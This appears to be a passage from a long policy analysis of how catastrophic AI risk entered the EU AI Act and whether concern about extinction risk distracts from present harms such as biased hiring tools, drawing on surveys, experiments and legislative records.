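Even so, a law based only on models would miss most of what makes AI harmful to particular people. CSET compares two systems that verify signatures, one for renewing driving licences and the other for checking postal ballots. They could run on identical software and make the same number of mistakes. Testing the software alone would not reveal that a driver might lose an afternoon to a licence mistake, while ballot mistakes could deprive people of their votes and perhaps change an election result.

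Use-based rules also put duties on people who can carry them out. The employer decides whether a manager reads the rejected CVs and whether an applicant can ask for a second look. The developer of a general model can't make those decisions for thousands of employers, many of which it doesn't know about. If the law made the developer responsible for every use, the developer might protect itself by banning the use of its model in recruitment, and employers could lose a tool that might have been fairer than their own managers.

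This is a strong defence of regulating uses, but it doesn't show that regulating uses is enough. It works only if somebody controls the use and will obey the law. An employer usually meets both conditions, but a terrorist controls the use and won't obey the law. During a test inside the laboratory, only the developer is in control.

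## How did catastrophic risk enter the EU's AI Act?

The final AI Act includes rules for AI models themselves, which the European Commission's 2021 proposal lacked. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, worked out these rules over two years. For most of that time, they argued about who is responsible under the rules for specific uses of AI when one company builds a hiring tool on another company's model. Catastrophic risk became important to the negotiation only in 2023.

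### From supply chains to foundation models

National governments first dealt with general-purpose AI by exempting it. Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, proposed a new Article 52a that November. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the accompanying explanation that selling a general-purpose system "should not, as such, trigger any of the requirements or obligations" of the law. If a recruitment firm turned a general model into a CV-screening service, all the duties would fall on the firm rather than the model's developer. In its progress report, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), Slovenia reasoned that the developer might have little or no influence over whether the finished product complied.

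France took over the EU Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed this approach. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reported that governments discussed the French text on 17 May. France justified the new duties by citing the "nature and complexity of the value chain", meaning the series of companies that contribute to a finished AI product (Council of the EU, 2022). BusinessEurope, a lobby group for employers, objected that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach", which is true if risk depends only on how a system is used.

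EU governments agreed on a common position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Under it, some of the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose AI that became part of a high-risk system. But the Commission would first have to consult, assess the likely effects and write a further legal act on how to apply them, according to the Council's press release (*Council of EU*, 2022).

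The Parliament went further. According to *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act*, ChatGPT led the Parliament to conclude that the law needed more substantial rules. In April 2023, a dozen of its members answered the pause letter, disagreeing with some of the letter's more alarmist statements but promising rules tailored to very powerful models.

The position the Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023 put duties directly on the developers of "foundation models", large models that other companies can adapt for many purposes. According to CSET's summary, developers would have to register their models, manage risks, check their data and keep documentation. Developers of generative AI would also have to try to prevent illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. If catastrophe had been the Parliament's main concern, one would expect it to have reserved these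 duties for the most capable models, but it did not.

The *Statement on AI Risk* cannot have prompted these rules, because the Parliament's committees approved them on 11 May, nearly three weeks before the statement came out. The pause letter may have helped prompt them.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement to the Parliament in her State of the Union speech on 13 September. She asked legislators to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible and proposed an international panel of experts on AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel. Her speech shows that catastrophic risk had become a respectable subject at the top of the EU, only three months after Vestager called extinction unlikely. It is weaker evidence that the statement changed the law, because she did not ask for a new rule on extinction risk.

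### France, Germany and Italy resist

By the autumn the negotiators were moving towards a graduated system, with stricter rules for more powerful models. Then Germany, France and Italy, the three largest EU countries, objected. Their joint paper called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to a Reuters report carried by Inquirer, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Euractiv (2023) reported that there would be no penalties at first, so it is unclear in what sense the self-regulation would have been mandatory.

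The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the U-turn to pressure from domestic AI companies. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were building models of this kind. The three governments argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI rather than in the technology itself. The Commission had used the same reasoning in 2021 to justify regulating AI in hiring and policing. In November 2023 the three governments used it to protect model developers from regulation, without offering stronger rules on present harms in exchange.

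Spain, which then chaired the Council, circulated a compromise on 28 November. The covering note, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), described the compromise's provisions as "only very limited obligations". But days before the last round of talks, Agence Europe's *AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that France, Germany and Italy did not support Spain's approach. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December.

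The final law was tougher than the Spanish draft in some ways and weaker in at least one:

| | Spanish draft, November 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation above which the strictest rules normally apply | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| Fundamental rights in the definition of systemic risk | Not mentioned | Included |
| Sources of risk that developers must assess | Sale and use of the model | Development, sale and use |
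| Who must evaluate their models | All developers of general-purpose models | Only developers of models with systemic risk |

France, Germany and Italy therefore failed to keep binding duties out of the law. They may still have limited those duties, since most developers were not required to evaluate their models.

### What counts as a systemic risk

The AI Act requires anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU to document it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training material, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers must also give information to companies that build on their models, so that a recruitment firm, for example, knows more about what it is buying. A smaller group, the developers of models with "systemic risk", has further duties.

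artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces the legal definition of systemic risk alongside those duties. The definition has three parts. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, roughly those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the models.

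The definition of systemic risk sets no minimum number of deaths. A model that helped someone start a pandemic would qualify, and a model that caused thousands of different hiring tools to reject women might too, if the problem came from its advanced capabilities. Systemic risk is a wider term than catastrophic risk, although the two overlap. *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act* notes that the UN's disaster-reduction office uses "systemic risk" for damage that cascades from one system to another, with "potentially existential consequences".

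Officials need a simpler test to decide which models to look at. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, they presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Engineers commonly estimate the total for a language model as

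$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words that it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just below the threshold. Doubling the number of parameters would take it to 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, well above.

In early 2024, when the law was nearly finished, probably only OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini passed the threshold, according to *Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act*. Outside estimates put both models below the threshold in the Spanish draft, though that draft also covered models with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

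Counting operations is useful mainly because a company can do it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But the count is a rough measure of danger. A small model specialised in designing viruses could do more damage than a huge one that mostly wrote advertisements. Engineers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. The law therefore lets a developer argue that its model is an exception, and lets the Commission designate a smaller model that is just as capable. *Recital 111* also calls for adjusting the threshold as technology changes.

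Once a model is in this group, its developer has four main duties:

- Evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level.
- Record serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.
- Protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

These duties address catastrophic risk much better than the 2021 proposal did, because they apply no matter what the model is for. In the earlier example, the company whose general model could explain how to make a virus more contagious would have to test for that ability even if it sold the model only for writing poems.

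The Act still leaves a gap before a model's release. Developers must assess risks from development, but the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A laboratory that keeps its most dangerous model for internal use might therefore argue that the rules do not apply to that model.

### Weapons, loss of control and the recitals

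The AI Act mentions bioweapons and machines escaping human control in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, but not in its articles. Recitals create no duties of their own, but courts and officials use them to interpret the articles.

*Recital 110* of the AI Act refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It also lists models that copy themselves or train other models, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including the risk that models might make weapons easier to develop. The same sentence mentions "harmful bias and discrimination", disinformation and threats to privacy.

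Legislators took much of this list from elsewhere, and the recital attributes it to "international approaches". The phrase about control matches the declaration governments signed at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, the day Harris spoke in London. Most of the other dangers appear in nearly the same words in a code of conduct the G7 had published two days earlier. Catastrophic risk seems to have entered the law's wording through diplomacy, late in a negotiation that had begun with the responsibilities of software suppliers. This may explain why the recital mixes catastrophes with discrimination, since the G7's list did too.

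*Tools for Navigating the EU AI Act* places systemic risk lower in the pyramid of risks than the uses the EU already called high-risk, for two main reasons. Systemic risks might never materialise, whereas a system on the list of high-risk uses is normally high-risk from the start. The seller of a high-risk system must also show that it complies with the law before selling it, which the developer of a general-purpose model does not have to do.

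The comparison of duties is fair, because a company has to complete more formal checks to sell a CV-screening tool than to release a model that might help somebody build a weapon. But uncertainty alone is a poor reason to put a danger lower in the pyramid. The pyramid also had a political purpose. Some people had proposed calling all general-purpose AI high-risk, which others thought unwarranted. Legislators created a separate category so that they could regulate the most powerful models without giving up the use-based design.

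### The Code of Practice

The instruction to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" is too vague for an engineer to follow. The law therefore provided for a code of practice to explain what developers should do, and independent experts delivered one to the Commission in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show that it complies with the law in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

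Under that chapter, signatories must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

The first three are standard examples of catastrophic risk. Manipulation is closer to Harris's worry about disinformation.

Developers must consider whether their model could pose a risk to fundamental rights, as well as to health, public security and society. If they conclude that it poses no systemic risk of that kind, they can skip the full assessment, which they can't do for bioweapons.

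The first draft of the voluntary code, in November 2024, named large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider, and civil society groups objected. The European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, complained that the change made protecting fundamental rights optional. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, left the process. The groups had a strong legal argument, because the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes fundamental rights. Although the code could not change that definition, it could affect which tests companies ran.

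There was a reasonable case for the change. A systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and a simple CV-ranking program can discriminate against women without having them. The AI Act already covered such programs in its rules on high-risk uses. The company that builds the program can also test it on real job applications, which the developer of the underlying model cannot do. But the argument depended on the rules on high-risk uses applying soon.

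### Which rules waited

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with different starting dates for different parts. From the start, the duties for general-purpose models were due to apply in August 2025, only a year before the rules for most high-risk uses, such as hiring. The rules for AI in products such as lifts and toys would follow in August 2027.

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that included a delay to the high-risk duties. The Commission first wanted the duties to start once technical standards and other guidance were ready, with final deadlines of December 2027 and August 2028. The Parliament and the governments made those deadlines fixed start dates. The Parliament approved the law in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *AI Act*, 2026). The governments gave final approval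 on 29 June (EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for hiring software would have started.

| Rules | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
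| Fines for developers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI for sexual deepfakes without consent and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, lending and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The most detailed rules on present harms were therefore delayed. The gap between the start dates of the duties for general-purpose models and those for hiring software grew from 12 months to 28. As of December 2026, the AI Office can fine a frontier model developer for failing to assess the risk of bioweapons, while the seller of a CV-screening tool has another year before it must check its training data for bias.

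Developers of general-purpose models also got extra time. The AI Office could not fine them during the first year, and they have until August 2027 to make the models they were already selling in August 2025 comply with the Act.

Some rules on present harms were not delayed. The bans on practices such as social scoring were the first part of the Act to apply, six months before the duties for general-purpose models. The Omnibus also added the ban on sexual deepfakes, which covers apps designed to "nudify" photographs. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the ban also applies to a system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images if the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. The provider of a general image generator can therefore break the law without intending that use. Another amendment lets more companies use sensitive personal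 data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias.

### Who wanted the delay

The Commission formally proposed the delay, but others had asked for one first. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in June 2025. In July more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause to the duties for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission publicly refused and let the duties for general-purpose models start on time. In September Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who had written an influential report on Europe's competitiveness, called for pausing only the high-risk stage. Two months later the Commission proposed a similar delay.

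The official reasons for the delay were mostly practical. A company can show that it meets the high-risk requirements by following technical standards, such as an agreed method for testing accuracy. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps updated, reports that the two European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of these standards in October 2026, and the rest were still unfinished. Many countries were also late setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Omnibus states that starting on time would have raised costs by more than was justified.

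The other reason was competitiveness. In its proposal, the European Commission described the Omnibus as part of a wider programme to strengthen the EU economy and "lighten the regulatory burdens" on people, businesses and administrations.

The companies wanted relief from both sets of duties, but the Commission delayed only the rules on present harms, where missing official standards gave it a better excuse. Developers of general-purpose models had no official standards either, and the Commission had not even requested any by October 2026, but they could follow the Code of Practice instead. The rules on present harms also covered far more businesses, so more people had a reason to complain about the cost. Nobody in this account asked for the delay so that officials could spend more time on catastrophic risk.

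Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes the opposite criticism of the Omnibus to the civil society groups. She thinks the law demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" because they only give the EU more time. Sellers of hiring software will indeed face largely the same duties in December 2027 as they would have in 2026.

However, the delay will have permanent effects on some products. The high-risk duties generally do not apply to a type of system that was already on the market when they start, unless its design changes significantly. Suppose a company launches its CV-ranking tool in November 2027. It can keep selling the same version to private employers for years without meeting the new requirements, whereas under the original dates it would have had to comply before the first sale. If the tool unfairly ranks a woman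 lower in 2029, she could still sue under European equality law, but the company would not have had to keep the records that might have shown her what went wrong.

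## Does worry about one kind of risk reduce worry about the other?

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to catastrophic risk takes attention away from present harms. Janet Haven, the director of the research institute Data & Society, was worried about this when she urged the US Senate not to let existential risk distract Congress. The EU's delay to its rules on hiring software is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because nobody seems to have asked for the delay in order to focus on catastrophic risk.

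The reverse hypothesis is that attention to present harms reduces concern about catastrophe. If people have a fixed amount of concern about AI, both hypotheses must be true. But concern about one kind of risk could also increase concern about the other. For example, someone who reads that AI might help design a virus may become more suspicious of the software that screens her job application.

If the distraction hypothesis is right, a month of news full of warnings about extinction should make the public worry less about biased algorithms. Newspapers should also print fewer stories about wrongful arrests, foundations should give less to groups that study discrimination, and legislators should hold fewer hearings on deepfakes and pass fewer laws against them. If the reverse hypothesis is right, a month of stories about deepfakes should similarly reduce concern about engineered pandemics. These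 reductions are hard to measure because they are relative to what would have happened without the stories. Researchers have measured them experimentally only for public worry.

### Three experiments with headlines

The best evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, so there were 10,800 participants in total. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the results.

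Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential threats from AI. Another read five about immediate harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation. A third read about AI's benefits, and the control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times, so that no group's texts would be more sensational than another's.

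Participants then rated each kind of risk. In February, Hoes and Gilardi asked only how capable AI was of causing it. They came to think that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in May they asked separately how likely the risk was within ten years and how significant the impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

The table shows the effect of reading about existential threats. The adjusted p-value accounts for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested, because some would look true by chance. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as evidence of a real effect.

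| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
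| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are positive, though only the one from February is clearly distinguishable from zero.

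The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A critic would predict such a fall, because a biased mortgage decision may look minor to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But the larger study in June found a slight rise. The published figures for June imply a likely range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which rules out a large distraction effect but not a small one, at least for headlines like these.

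Immediate harms also worried people more to begin with. In the June study, participants considered them more likely than existential risks and considered AI more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of both about equally, which is surprising if they were imagining extinction. A ten-point scale may be too short to capture the difference, since a person who rates mass unemployment a 9 can rate extinction only one point higher.

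The experiments have other limits. Reading five headlines is little exposure compared with years of news. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas a minister can't spend the same limited time on both. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people to rank risks by impact and offered them a petition on responsible AI, which are closer to real choices, but their article concentrates on the ratings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was more cautious than the title of her article with Gilardi, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" happening at the expense of present problems.

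The article doesn't report a test of whether reading about immediate harms reduces worry about existential risks. One group in the experiments read only about immediate harms and then rated existential risks, and Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so someone else could check fairly easily. The effect may not be the same in both directions. Stories about chatbots that get simple facts wrong, for example, might make a machine takeover seem less plausible.

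### Worry is not the same as attention

Psychologists asked a similar question about climate change when COVID-19 arrived. According to the finite-pool-of-worry hypothesis, people have limited emotional resources, so a new worry displaces an old one. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* contrasts this with the affect-generalization hypothesis, in which worry about one danger increases worry about others.

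Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents considered it a bigger threat than the virus. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* calls the evidence mixed, and cites research in which worry about the climate did fall during the pandemic and during armed conflicts.

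Worry seems more likely to spill over between two AI risks than between a virus and the climate, because the AI risks involve the same technology and often the same companies. The February result fits this, since reading about existential threats made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harms too.

*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) reports the most useful finding for the AI dispute. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. Hoes and Gilardi measured worry, while the distraction hypothesis is about attention. If AI resembles climate change in this respect, critics could be right that talk of catastrophic risk draws attention away from present harms such as facial recognition, even if people stay just as worried about those harms.

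### What gets people to act

Officials are more likely to hear from worried people who act on their concerns. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The study tested 18 messages on 1,063 people on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes (jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk).

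Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least, so a typical respondent saw each message three or four times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating every message as very important. A message that respondents pick as most compelling and least compelling equally often scores about zero.

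Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and those about existential risk scored lowest overall. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups. It did best among 18- to 24-year-olds, ranking fourth out of six.

The test included only three messages about extinction, a small sample of the possible ones, and one badly received message was enough to pull down the score for the whole mental-health theme. The scores are also relative, so they show only that respondents preferred other messages, and warnings of extinction may still mobilize some people. Picking a message in a survey is much easier than writing to a senator, so a preference may not lead to political action. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought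 it was up to them to retrain.

The researchers came from the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State, which work on policy or campaigns. Their main worry is existential risk, which they want governments to reduce, so its low score was inconvenient for them. But it suited their proposal to mobilize the public around everyday harms and hope for rules, such as compulsory testing, that also guard against catastrophe. They admitted that such a campaign might produce only parental controls for chatbots.

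The result suggests why an official might put present harms first even if worrying about one kind of risk doesn't make the public worry less about the other. A constituent might be equally afraid of an engineered pandemic and of a chatbot that talks to her son about suicide, but write to her representative only about the chatbot, because she can picture what happened and knows what she wants done. If a thousand others do the same, the representative will correctly conclude that voters care about chatbots, but she would be wrong to infer that they don't fear pandemics.

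Still, people seem to respond to dangers they can picture, and these are not always present harms. Many of the jobs people fear losing to AI are ones they still have, while a death that has already happened can seem remote to someone who doesn't know the victim. The messages about weapons also did better than those about existential risk, though both concern catastrophes. Present harms have an advantage because photographs and names make them easier to picture.

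A British survey gives a different ranking. For Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a report by a consultancy that advises companies on communications, pollsters asked 102 members of Parliament (MPs) which argument against more use of AI would most persuade MPs:

| Argument | MPs choosing it | Public naming it the main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and abuse | 31% | 22% |
| Unpredictable, large-scale harm | 29% | 24% |
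| Loss of middle-income jobs | 17% | 15% |
| Damage to creative industries | 10% | 13% |
| Electricity and other resources | 8% | 6% |
| Surveillance and bias | 5% | 11% |

With only 102 MPs, the gap between the top two answers is not meaningful. But large-scale harm did much better among the MPs than extinction did in the American test, and jobs did worse. The wording probably explains some of this. The British argument was that AI was developing faster than the rules for it and might do "large-scale or irreversible harm", which a person can accept without believing that everyone will die. The questions also differed, and the drawback that worries people most may not be the one that gets them to sign a petition.

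MPs ranked one present harm, fraud, at the top and another, surveillance and bias, at the bottom. Fraud can happen to any voter, while a biased algorithm mostly hurts particular groups. An official could therefore sincerely put present harms first and still never address discrimination, including wrongful arrests.

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Across both surveys, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance over the coming decades and 69% expected it to increase misinformation. About a quarter said they didn't know how it would affect the chance of a war between great powers. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% between the surveys. The second survey ran in May and June 2023, when warnings of human extinction from AI were in the headlines, so the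 warnings did not stop officials from wanting regulation. We can't tell whether the warnings increased support, because ChatGPT also came out between the surveys.

### News, money and laws

Surveys can't show whether news coverage of one kind of AI risk has displaced coverage of the other. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that coverage moved sharply towards warnings after ChatGPT's release, and that journalists more often wrote about "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without saying which ones. Because these dangers are unspecified, neither side of the dispute can count them as present harms or catastrophic risks.

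Other work suggests that catastrophe never dominated the news. According to *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the press stresses tangible problems such as misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental damage more than researchers do. In Sweden, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) examined opinion articles and other argumentative texts and found that long-term risk was "not very present", and that academics, more than politicians, led the debate. These studies describe the mix of coverage. To test for distraction, a researcher would have to show that stories about extinction replaced stories about harms such as discrimination, rather than stories unrelated to AI.

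Grunewald's review, published in late 2023, was the broadest early attempt to check the hypothesis. It looked at what had happened to policy, funding and public interest since warnings of extinction became prominent that spring. Grunewald worked in AI governance and was closer to the people who worry about catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues relied on the review in their case against the distraction argument.

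President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organisation, $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. It also gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, after giving it $1 million over three years. In a simple statistical model of Google searches, more interest in existential risk went with less interest in copyright but more interest in Emily Bender. It had no clear association with interest in most other topics.

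The review is good evidence against the most alarming version of the hypothesis, in which funding for ethics work and interest in it disappeared, but much weaker evidence against a milder version. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so they may have decided on some of the August funding before the warnings. The search model assumed that no hidden cause drove interest in both subjects. The review also covers only the first few months of a dispute that is now more than three years old.

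American state laws from the same year fit the review's conclusion. Hatz and colleagues report that state legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before, and enacted 14. Arizona, Minnesota and Texas passed laws on AI in law enforcement, six states limited its use in profiling people, and three dealt with AI-generated content and deepfakes in political advertising. Legislators kept writing laws about present harms while extinction was in the headlines for much of the year. Without those headlines, they might have written more of these laws, or fewer if general alarm about AI put the subject on the agenda.

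### Why governments may have to choose

Voters can worry about both kinds of risk at once, but legislators have limited hearing time and few staff, so studying bioweapons leaves them less time to learn how a benefits algorithm works. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, says in *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* that British parliamentarians often have only two to five staff to cover every subject. Expertise is also scarce. In the survey by Hatz and colleagues, 52% of local officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and only 30% felt well enough informed.

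Even so, more time for one risk need not mean less for the other. Suppose a committee holds 20 days of hearings a year, four of them on present AI harms, and then adds two days on engineered pandemics. If both days come out of the time for fisheries, present harms lose nothing. If one comes out of the hearings on facial recognition, present harms lose half a day for every day that catastrophe gains. In general, if $h_P$ is the time for present harms and $h_C$ the time for catastrophic risk, the crowding-out rate is

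$$c = -\frac{\Delta h_P}{\Delta h_C}$$

where $\Delta$ means the change that the extra interest in catastrophe causes. A rate of 1 is complete distraction and a rate of 0 is none. A negative rate would mean that hearings on catastrophe led to extra hearings on present harms. For the mirror image, the two terms change places.

Attention to one kind of AI risk should displace attention to the other most in bodies that deal only with AI. A parliament can take time from another subject, such as fisheries, but an AI institute that has a fixed budget and studies only bias and bioweapons can spend more on one only by spending less on the other.

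In parliaments, at least, rapid growth in attention to one AI topic has not reduced attention to the rest. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) covers about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The share of speeches that mentioned AI or related technologies rose from 1.06% to 1.70%, and the share of those that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Multiplying these figures shows that speeches on AI and work tripled, from about 0.19% of all speeches to 0.57%, while speeches on all other aspects of AI combined grew from about 0.87% to 1.13%. Both increases presumably came at the expense of subjects unrelated to AI.

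However, Chueri and Törnberg did not count speeches on catastrophic risk, so those could have fallen while speeches on chips or deepfakes rose. Their results also suggest that enthusiasm about economic growth may take more time away from both kinds of risk than either takes from the other. When speakers discussing AI and work proposed a response, 55.2% of the proposals were to invest in AI or help people adopt it, and only 21.8% were to regulate or restrict it.

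A single meeting can cover both kinds of risk, though not necessarily well. At a congressional roundtable in April 2026, one member asked whether AI-generated pornography of real people should be illegal, another worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, and participants also discussed existential fears, according to the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Hearings also have limited seats for witnesses. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) found that participants in a series of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. They may have taken seats both from people harmed by current AI, such as a claimant who has lost her benefits, and from experts on catastrophic risk, such as a biosecurity specialist.

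In Britain, catastrophic risk has gained some legislative time. More than 100 parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's statement on extinction risk by February 2026. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that two debates in the House of Lords followed the campaign, that a committee approved another debate for MPs, and that a cross-party group proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill in March. There seems to be no study of what Parliament would have discussed instead.

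*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, reaches much the same view of the evidence: Hoes and Gilardi's results count against a simple version of distraction in individual minds, but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. The tests that exist are mostly of the easier questions:

| What might be limited | Evidence so far | Test that seems to be missing |
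|---|---|---|
| Public worry | Three experiments on headlines about catastrophe | A published test of the mirror image, and of years of exposure |
| News coverage | Counts of the risks that journalists mention | Whether stories about one risk replace stories about the other |
| Funding | Grants to a few ethics organisations up to 2023 | What the same funders would have given without the warnings |
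| Legislative time | Counts of speeches on AI, and on AI and work | Separate counts for present harms and catastrophic risk, including hearings |
| Laws | Lists of what legislatures passed | Whether a bill on one risk failed because legislators turned to the other |

Some of the missing tests would be easy to run. Chueri and Törnberg used a computer search to find 19,411 speeches that might be about AI, then had a language model sort them by whether they dealt with work. Researchers could sort the same speeches by whether they dealt with present harms, catastrophic risk or both, and follow individual MPs over time. If MPs who began to talk about extinction then talked less about discrimination than similar colleagues did, that would be the first direct evidence of distraction inside a parliament.

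## When did present harms displace catastrophic-risk policy?

Sorting speeches would show what legislators talked about, but not whether any policy suffered for it. That takes a look at particular decisions. Present harms displaced a catastrophic-risk policy if three things happened:

1. A government or legislature had a measure against catastrophic risk, or was considering one.
2. Officials gave present harms as a reason against it.
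3. They then dropped or weakened it.

In a pure case of displacement, a minister would cancel a plan to make suppliers check who orders synthetic DNA, and announce that she needs the staff to audit a benefits algorithm.

Real cases are harder to judge because officials usually give several reasons, and the one they stress may not be their main motive. A governor who fears losing technology companies might prefer to talk about deepfakes. It therefore helps to look at what he did next, especially whether he accepted a similar measure. The test also misses measures that nobody proposed because everyone was busy with something else.

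### The House of Lords committee

In February 2024 a committee of the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the UK Parliament, came close to making the distraction hypothesis official policy. In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the Communications and Digital Committee judged it almost certain that no existential risk would materialise in the three years it considered, and highly likely that none would within a decade. In its summary, the committee called such concerns "exaggerated" and wrote that they "must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities".

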